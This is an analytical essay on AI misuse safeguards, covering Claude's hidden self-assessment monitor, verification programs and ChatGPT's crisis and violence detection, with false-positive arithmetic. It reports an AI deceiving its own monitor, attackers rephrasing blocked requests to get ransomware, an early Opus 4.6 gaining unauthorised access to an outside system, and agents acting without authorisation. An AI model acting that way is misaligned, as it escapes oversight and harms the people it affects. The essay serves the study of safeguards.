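Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity safeguards of Fable 5.1, the next version, produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still may not write code to exploit them. The 60% therefore doesn't show that the classifier has become that much better at telling defenders from attackers.

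The filters on the Opus models have changed with the models' abilities. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 hands cybersecurity requests to another model less often than Fable 5 does, and it doesn't hand off biology requests at all, because Anthropic considers it less capable of dangerous research. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so Anthropic gave it filters similar to Fable 5's, and it hands flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A user who upgrades from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 may therefore see more false positives.

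### Checking who the user is

If a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask the same question about growing a virus, information about the user can help tell them apart. Suppose someone planning harm is 100 times as likely to ask the question as an innocent user. If one in 10,000 people who ask about biology is planning harm, the question raises the probability that the user is planning harm to about 1%. If only one in a million staff at verified laboratories is planning harm, the same question raises that probability to about 0.01%. With a cut-off of 0.1%, the operator should flag the question from the general public and answer it for the laboratory.

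Anthropic runs two programs of this kind. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology filters, and the Cyber Verification Program does something similar for security teams. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Opus 5.5 among the models it covers, but that model's help page still says it isn't available there.

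Verification can reduce false positives without loosening the filters for everyone, but it helps only people who can prove who they are and what they do. When Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* appeared in August, the company had enrolled only the first participants in its life-sciences program, and other biology researchers still had to use Opus models for professional work. The program is for organisations, so an independent researcher may not qualify. Verification also makes some false negatives more serious, because anyone who takes over a verified account gets a stronger model with fewer filters.

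## Claude's self-assessment, which flags for review instead of blocking

The filters on Fable 5 act before the user has a complete answer. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also run a check that starts only after Claude has replied and never interrupts the chat. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls it self-assessment because the model that wrote the replies also judges the conversation. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that it covers a large part of Claude's traffic and is available on every model released since Fable 5. Users still get their answer when the check flags a conversation by mistake, but they also get it when the flag is correct.

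### A hidden question after each reply

After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence explanation.

The user sees neither the instruction nor the verdict. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that both also stay out of the later conversation. A mistaken verdict at turn 3 therefore can't influence the verdict at turn 4, but the message that caused the mistake is still in the conversation and may cause it again.

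A second, more hostile 凤凰网 article, *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026), retells two of Anthropic's examples. In one, a user who claimed to be running a security exercise got Claude to write ransomware over several turns. Claude then gave the conversation the highest priority, 10, and recorded that it hadn't refused. In the other, Claude refused the request but still flagged the conversation, with a priority of 5. Self-assessment therefore counts an attempt as harmful even if it fails. Because the verdict records refusals separately, reviewers can start with the attempts that succeeded.

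The check takes little extra compute because the intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, in the KV cache, so Claude doesn't have to read everything again. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, in *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, reports about ten extra tokens per check and less than 2% more compute, compared with about 24% for an earlier Anthropic safeguard. Ten tokens leave little room for an explanation, so harmless conversations presumably get a much shorter verdict. The newest Constitutional Classifiers add only about 1%, but they cover a few kinds of weapon, while self-assessment covers anything that may break Anthropic's usage policy.

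### Learning to judge without learning to comply

Anthropic trained Claude for this task using a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the teacher. The teacher received the full safety rules and wrote example verdicts for Claude to learn from. For each rule, the training material included both violations and harmless requests that resemble them, such as a student's exam question about software vulnerabilities.

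Many of the training conversations showed Claude going along with a harmful request. To avoid teaching it to do so, the researchers calculated the training penalty only on the verdict. A second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewarded Claude for a valid format, for correctly identifying harm, its category, its subcategory and any refusal, and for a priority score close to the teacher's.

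Accuracy rose steeply with model size. At a false positive rate of 1%, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations, the next two caught 44% and 53%, and the largest caught 96%. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a paper from outside Anthropic, likewise argues that detecting misuse is itself a capability, so developers could use more powerful models for it.

The researchers also removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data to see whether Claude could still recognise them. 凤凰网 reports that recall hardly fell, staying at 80% to 90% or more for fraud. Claude had presumably learned what fraud is before this training, so the test shows that the skill of writing verdicts carries over to other subjects, not that Claude can recognise a kind of harm it has never encountered.

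### What the 78% is a share of

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones (those with a score of 7 or above). Zhang and colleagues report a false positive rate of 1%, presumably the share of conversations that the stronger classifier passed but self-assessment flagged.

Both percentages measure agreement with another classifier, not recall. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier correctly flags 800 of them. Self-assessment flags 78% of those, or 624. Its true recall is then between 62% and 82%, depending on how many of the other 200 it flags. The stronger classifier may also have flagged some harmless conversations, in which case self-assessment is counted as correct when it flags them too.

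Claude learned its verdicts from a stronger model, so it will tend to miss whatever that model misses. If the reference classifier uses the same model or a closely related one, comparing its verdicts with Claude's can't reveal those misses.

The 1% could also be too high, because some of those flags may be correct. According to 凤凰网, more than half of the offending organisations that self-assessment identified had not set off any other safeguard in the previous month. About a third of its flags were for behaviour that Anthropic's existing rules didn't cover, including cases in which Claude, working as an agent, took actions the user hadn't authorised. Those flags can't be counted as right or wrong until someone decides whether the behaviour is a violation.

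The rate for long conversations is also uncertain because Claude gives a new verdict after every reply. If 1% of the verdicts on harmless conversations were wrong and the errors were independent, about 39% of harmless conversations with 50 replies would be flagged at least once. The share would be lower if the errors clustered in the same conversations.

### Asking the model that was fooled

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the same model that just produced the answer. Small moderation models understand less of the context, but the argument that persuaded Claude to cooperate has not influenced them. Self-assessment works only if Claude can recognise the deception when asked a different question.

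The ransomware example shows that it sometimes can. But the attacks that most need a second check are those that got past Claude's training, and Claude is probably worse at judging these than at judging the average conversation. The 78% agreement rate covers all flagged conversations, so it doesn't show how well Claude judges these attacks.

Misbehaviour by the model itself is even harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge, as 凤凰网 reports, that a model may be too lenient about its own actions. A model that had learned to deceive people could hide its misbehaviour in both its reply and its verdict. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model can't get around by arguing. Anthropic keeps its separate real-time safeguards running.

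### Why Anthropic doesn't use it to block

Anthropic tested self-assessment as a blocking system on 24 forbidden tasks. Attackers succeeded 79% of the time without a safeguard and 54% of the time when a flag immediately stopped the conversation. Press reports put their success rate against a dedicated blocking system at 25%. These percentages correspond to 19, 13 and 6 tasks, so different outcomes on a few tasks would have changed them noticeably.

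The result was weak because a block shows the attacker which message caused the problem, and the attacker can rephrase that message until one version passes. When self-assessment only flagged attempts for review, it caught 21 of the 24. A persistent user who gets no warning has no reason to change approach, and each further message gives Claude another chance to notice.

The 21 flags are attempts that Claude noticed, while the 54% is the share of attacks that succeeded, so comparing them doesn't show that self-assessment works better when it only flags. Without a block, the attackers would presumably have succeeded about 79% of the time, as they did without any safeguard. A blocking system can also record its flags for later review, so the main advantage of flagging silently is that the attacker gets no feedback to learn from.

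Anthropic's announcement has reduced that advantage, because attackers now know the check exists. They still can't tell which of their messages it flags.

### When a later review is good enough

A wrong block denies an innocent user an answer, while a wrong flag for review takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and may expose a private conversation to a stranger. If the wrong flag does less harm, the cost rule allows a lower threshold for flagging than for blocking, but only if a later review still prevents enough of the damage from harmful conversations.

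If a harmful conversation is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the cut-off for blocking is about 0.1%, as before. If a wrong flag for review does a twentieth as much harm as a wrong block, the cut-off for flagging depends on how much damage the review prevents. It is 0.01% if the review prevents half the damage because the attacker would have continued for weeks, and 0.5% if the review prevents only 1% because the attacker already has everything they need. Review after the fact therefore suits long campaigns much better than requests where a single answer does most of the harm.

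The cases Anthropic has publicised fit this pattern. In August, self-assessment found that a single API customer had committed more than 100,000 violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, it led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to automate scams in which criminals win a victim's trust before taking their money. In both cases, closing the account could prevent further misuse, but self-assessment hadn't stopped any of the earlier requests.

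An operator that keeps its records can also discover a miss much later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case from the company's own security tests. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system because of a configuration error. A search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the incident, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic first stage that passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. It found no further incidents as serious as the four already known.

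### How many flags people would have to read

Suppose Claude has a million conversations a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. If self-assessment catches 78% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so about 7% of the flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 900 hours, or an eight-hour day for 112 reviewers.

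The priority score makes the queue manageable. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations are serious, and self-assessment flags 94 of them and scores them all at 7 or above. If one false flag in 50 also scores that high, reviewers get about 294 conversations a day, which three people could read. Roughly a third of these flags would be correct. But nobody would read the other 686 harmful conversations that self-assessment flagged, so they would in effect be missed unless Anthropic used those flags in some other way.

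Anthropic also groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its enforcement staff. In the same example, a harmless conversation has a 0.02% chance of a high-priority false flag. A customer with 20 conversations a day would almost never get two such flags in a day by chance, but a company with 100,000 would get about 20. Unless the nightly list adjusts for size, large customers will appear on it even if all their conversations are harmless. A security firm could also appear because the same kind of work can set off false flags repeatedly.

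When users are legitimate security testers, an administrator can add a note to the hidden instruction with the name of the system they have permission to examine. Claude then doesn't flag work on that system but still flags attacks on other systems. Like Anthropic's verification programs, this reduces false positives by adding information that isn't in the conversation.

In a separate review at Anthropic, knowing who had written the flagged messages removed about 95% of the queue. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack tests, which left 62. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the attack tests.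 They found no clearly concerning misuse, although reading flagged transcripts can't reveal misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

### Objections to hidden monitoring

When Anthropic publicised the system on X at the end of October, it drew angry comments. One commenter quoted by 凤凰网 wrote that users should decide for themselves what is moral. Another pointed out that a 1% false positive rate still affects many innocent people when so many use Claude. The example above supports the second objection, since nearly 10,000 harmless conversations a day would be flagged, though reviewers would read only about 200 of them.

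According to Business Today, Anthropic says self-assessment is passive and collects no additional data. It examines conversations Claude has already processed, under the company's existing data policies. But Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation, so a false positive can still affect how long the company stores an innocent user's conversation and who reads it.

The secrecy does less harm here than under Anthropic's abandoned plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers, because a hidden flag doesn't change the reply. But users who don't know about a flag can't explain the conversation or report a mistake, so reviewers have to catch errors without their help. 凤凰网 also blames self-assessment for sudden account bans that puzzled developers, but offers no evidence of a link.

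Customers with a zero-data-retention contract, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations, are exempt from self-assessment. On 23 November, Anthropic opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, another monitoring system, for these customers. The system looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

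When the system finds something suspicious, the customer's security team reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that Anthropic receives data about the monitoring but can't see the prompts or replies. This protects an innocent employee's conversations from Anthropic's staff, though not from the employer's. It also means Anthropic relies on the customer to report honestly. If the organisation itself is misusing Claude, its reviewers can call a correct flag a false positive, and Anthropic can't read the transcript to check.

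## ChatGPT, with distress and threats in long chats

Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to stop people who want to misuse Claude. OpenAI also has to watch for ChatGPT users whose state of mind gets worse over weeks of chatting and who aren't trying to get past any filter. When OpenAI detects such a user, it can show a helpline number, have an employee read the chat, alert a relative or contact the police. A false positive does far more harm if it leads to a call to the police than if it only shows someone a helpline number they don't need.

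### Safeguards that weaken in long chats

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules.

In that example the chatbot's own training fails. OpenAI also runs classifiers that are supposed to block such replies, but it reported that some got through, usually because the classifier had underestimated how serious they were. The company was adjusting its thresholds. It didn't publish a rate for either failure.

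OpenAI's response to a detection depended on who was in danger. If a user seemed to be planning to hurt others, a small team read the conversation and could ban the account or, if the threat was serious and imminent, tell the police. For self-harm, the post describes helplines and blocked replies but no human review. OpenAI didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

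### 377 flagged messages

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on the day of that post. Their son, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The following figures are allegations in the *First Amended Complaint* by the parents' lawyers, Edelson PC.

The lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags increased from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, but OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The last image he uploaded, on the day he died, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk. If so, the system must have scored the image without taking into account the months of warning signs that preceded it.

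OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

Both accounts could be true. A suggestion to seek help responds to one message, and a system that treats the hundredth flag like the first can detect most of the warning signs without ever escalating its response. Edelson PC alleges that this happened because OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to assume good intentions afresh in each interaction. If so, the main failure was the lack of a rule requiring stronger action after repeated detections.

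Such a rule is harder to write than it sounds, because his use of ChatGPT also grew. The lawyers counted a few dozen chats a day in January and more than 300 a day in April. If a chat here means one message, 20 flags a week in April were about 1% of his messages, and the share in winter was probably similar. A rule based on the share of suspicious turns, such as Peak + Accumulation, would have missed the increase in flags.

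A weekly count of flags would have caught it, but would also penalise heavy users. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, a harmless user who sends 300 a day will get about 21 false flags a week. An operator could count only high-scoring flags, or have somebody read the flagged messages once there are enough of them.

Edelson PC also cites OpenAI documentation that puts the moderation system's accuracy on self-harm at up to 99.8%. But if one message in 500 concerned self-harm, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate too.

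### Routing, context and alerts

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. These models should handle the subject more carefully, whereas Claude Fable 5 sends flagged users to a weaker model. The main effect of a false positive on an innocent ChatGPT user is therefore probably a slower answer.

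According to The Decoder, OpenAI's tests that autumn found that the share of suicide-related replies meeting the company's standards had risen from 77% to 91%, so about one in eleven still fell short. OpenAI also described the updated model as more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. That is a good result if it refers to whole conversations, but if it refers to single replies, a chat with 50 of them could contain two or three bad ones.

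OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the next change, an optional feature that lets an adult user name someone for the company to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. It extends an earlier system that alerts the parents of teenagers.

When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, within an hour if possible. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in with the user. The message includes no details of the chat.

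OpenAI admits that an alert may not always reflect what the person is going through, but gives no rate of wrong or missed alerts. A wrong alert does less harm because the user chose the contact, knows that an alert may be sent, and can tell the contact it was a mistake. Users can't correct the hidden flags from Claude's self-assessment in this way. But because users know about the alerts, someone who fears one may stop confiding in ChatGPT.

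A week later, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described how ChatGPT had begun using earlier warning signs. A request that looks ordinary may mean something else if the same user expressed despair an hour before. When the signs are spread over separate chats, a model writes short factual notes called safety summaries. ChatGPT keeps these for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

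In tests with long single conversations, safe replies improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these figures are hard to interpret. If they are relative increases, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary can do more harm than a mistake in a single reply, since it may make ChatGPT respond more cautiously in every related chat until the summary expires.

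To check for side effects, OpenAI compared replies in everyday chats with and without the summaries, and found no meaningful difference in what users preferred. This is reassuring about everyday chats, but it is much weaker evidence about chats with someone who is grieving or writing a crime novel, which are far more likely to resemble a crisis.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, the non-profit Common Sense Media tested the parental alerts in 2026 by setting up more than a dozen accounts and holding conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. No alert was timely, and alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.

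OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours, so much of the testing may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media said it had linked some of the accounts for long enough. The sample was also small, so even if 12 accounts were set up properly and none produced a timely alert, the true rate of timely alerts could still be as high as 22%.

### Tumbler Ridge

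On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in June 2025 an automated system flagged the user's messages about scenes of gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to contact the police. OpenAI's rule for doing so required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The company decided the account didn't meet that rule and banned the user instead.

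OpenAI set a high threshold for alerting police. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, the company weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

The classifier flagged the account and reviewers banned it, but they missed the threat when they decided not to refer the case. The ban did little to protect other people because it only stopped the attacker from using that account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed that the attacker had also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public.

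O'Leary also said that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals in the preceding months. Reviewers can now refer a case even if the user hasn't discussed the target, the means and the timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

An invented example shows how such a change can affect both errors. Suppose that people planning an attack mention each of the three elements half the time, independently, and that harmless users who write about violence mention each a fifth of the time. A rule that requires all three elements would refer 12.5% of the planners and 0.8% of the harmless users. A rule that requires at least two would refer 50% and 10.4%, which raises recall fourfold and the false positive rate thirteenfold. OpenAI's reviewers use judgement rather than a count, so the real figures will differ, but looser criteria generally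 raise both rates.

Judging the old rule fairly, rather than with hindsight, would require knowing how many users OpenAI had banned for similar content who never hurt anyone. O'Leary's letter doesn't give that number. It's also uncertain whether calling the police would have prevented the attack. They already knew the attacker, had visited the home several times over mental health concerns, and had once temporarily removed firearms. British Columbia nevertheless sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

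Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects the stricter approach to flag more people wrongly. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he points to automatic reporting of child abuse images, which has wrongly flagged parents who photographed their child in the bath. His other example is no-fly lists, which have barred innocent people from flying. These people struggled to get their names removed, and much of the harm came from how long they stayed on the list.

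BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* also reports that, according to the minister, OpenAI will review earlier cases under its new criteria and refer some to the police. OpenAI didn't confirm this. If it happens, the police could hear about a conversation that reviewers had once judged not serious enough to report.

### Ending chats that dwell on violence

OpenAI went further on 30 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with information that could be misused. It will also be able to end a conversation when the user seems fixated on violence. Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI may temporarily suspend users who repeatedly have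 such conversations, and will tell parents if it suspends their child's account.

This is the kind of rule that Adam Raine's parents say was missing, although it covers violence rather than self-harm. False positives also add up under such a rule. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly ends 5% of a crime writer's chats about a book, and three ended chats lead to a suspension. The writer would be suspended after about 60 chats on average.

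OpenAI openly accepts false positives when the user is a teenager. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that ChatGPT will restrict practical information about weapons and security systems even when a question "appears harmless". The rule deliberately covers harmless requests, as Anthropic's safety margin for Fable 5 does.

OpenAI also announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no baseline. If ChatGPT has 500 million users, 200 referrals amount to one for every 2.5 million users, so wrong referrals were very rare even if every referral was a mistake. It is unknown how many dangerous users OpenAI failed to refer. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

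### A higher threshold for a more drastic step

A single threshold can't suit every response, because the harms from mistakes differ so much. A missed crisis can end in a death. A needless support message is a small annoyance, though someone who gets one every day may stop talking about their grief. A needless alert to a friend can embarrass the user or strain the friendship, and a needless police visit can be frightening and even dangerous.

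The cost rule from the beginning works for each step separately. Let c be the extra harm that a step does if the user is safe, and b the extra harm that it prevents if the danger is real, both compared with stopping at the step before. The operator should take the step if the probability of real danger is at least

c / (b + c).

The table uses invented costs, measured in needless support messages.

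| Step | Extra harm if the user is safe (c) | Extra harm prevented if the danger is real (b) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a support message | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Have a person review the chat | 20 | 400 | 5% |
| Refer the case to the police | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

If the classifier estimates a 3% chance of danger, ChatGPT should only show a helpline number. At 20%, a person should read the chat. If the reviewer finds that the user is quoting song lyrics, the probability falls and no further action is needed. A concrete plan may raise the probability above 50%, which justifies a referral. The review is useful mainly because it improves the estimate before the operator does anything drastic.

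Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are in real danger, and that the thresholds produce these results:

| Step | Users in danger | Other users | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support message | 900 | 20,000 | 4% |
| Human review | 700 | 3,000 | 19% |
| Referral | 300 | 100 | 75% |

If the operator applied the 1% threshold to referrals, it would report 20,000 people who were safe to the police. If it applied the 50% threshold to support messages, only 300 of the 1,000 users in danger would see one. With separate thresholds, 900 of the users in danger get at least a helpline number, and the police hear about 100 people who were safe. The operator can accept that 96% of its support messages are unnecessary because each does little harm.

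Repeated flags fit between the first two steps. Twenty flagged messages in a week could easily raise the probability that someone is in danger to more than 5%, which isn't proof but is enough that a person should read the messages. The reviewer can also tell whether the flags share an innocent cause, such as a nurse's work or a novel.

The thresholds depend on whom the operator contacts. If a needless alert to a friend the user has chosen does a tenth as much harm as a needless police visit, and a warranted alert prevents as much harm as a warranted visit, the last threshold falls from 50% to about 9%. This is a good argument for Trusted Contact. If a police visit prevents only a tenth as much harm in a suicidal crisis, because it may frighten the person further, the threshold rises to about 91%. OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police, but the smaller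 benefit of a visit would be another reason.

For a planned mass shooting, b is much larger. If a referral prevents 100 times as much harm as in the table, the threshold falls to about 1%, which supports OpenAI's decision to loosen its criteria. But at that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 borderline referrals would concern people who were never going to hurt anyone. Police who received many such reports might take each one less seriously, so a referral would prevent less harm and the threshold would have to rise. Most people who write violent scenes have far less than a 1% chance of carrying one out, so even this low threshold wouldn't justify reporting them all.

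### When refusing is the mistake

A chatbot can avoid giving harmful advice by refusing to discuss suicide. The law firm Edelson PC criticises OpenAI for abandoning outright refusals in May 2024 and telling ChatGPT to stay in conversations about suicide. The firm argues that any reasonable system would have suggested help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) gives advice that counts against relying on refusals. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's view that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". A model that refused every question about self-harm would score well on a test that counted refusals, but it would not support users or direct them to human help.

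One advantage of a fixed refusal is that a long conversation is less likely to wear it down. Withholding dangerous details while continuing to talk is better for the user, provided the chatbot keeps withholding them over hundreds of messages. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that ChatGPT sometimes failed to do this. Continuing the conversation is therefore easiest to justify when the operator also has a rule for bringing in a person.

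Ryan also reports that Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations, because people often obtain harmful information by escalating gradually. A model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, may be an example. Edelson PC cites OpenAI's own results, in which the model correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in a single-prompt test but only 73.5% in a multi-turn test. The multi-turn test may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference.

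Anthropic also advises developers to measure how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, to check AI graders against human experts, and to report the statistical uncertainty. OpenAI's May 2026 tests covered difficult cases and everyday chats, but everyday chats are too easy to reveal most false positives. A harder test would use long, harmless conversations with bereaved people, nurses and crime writers, and record how often ChatGPT became more guarded, ended the chat or sent it to a reviewer.
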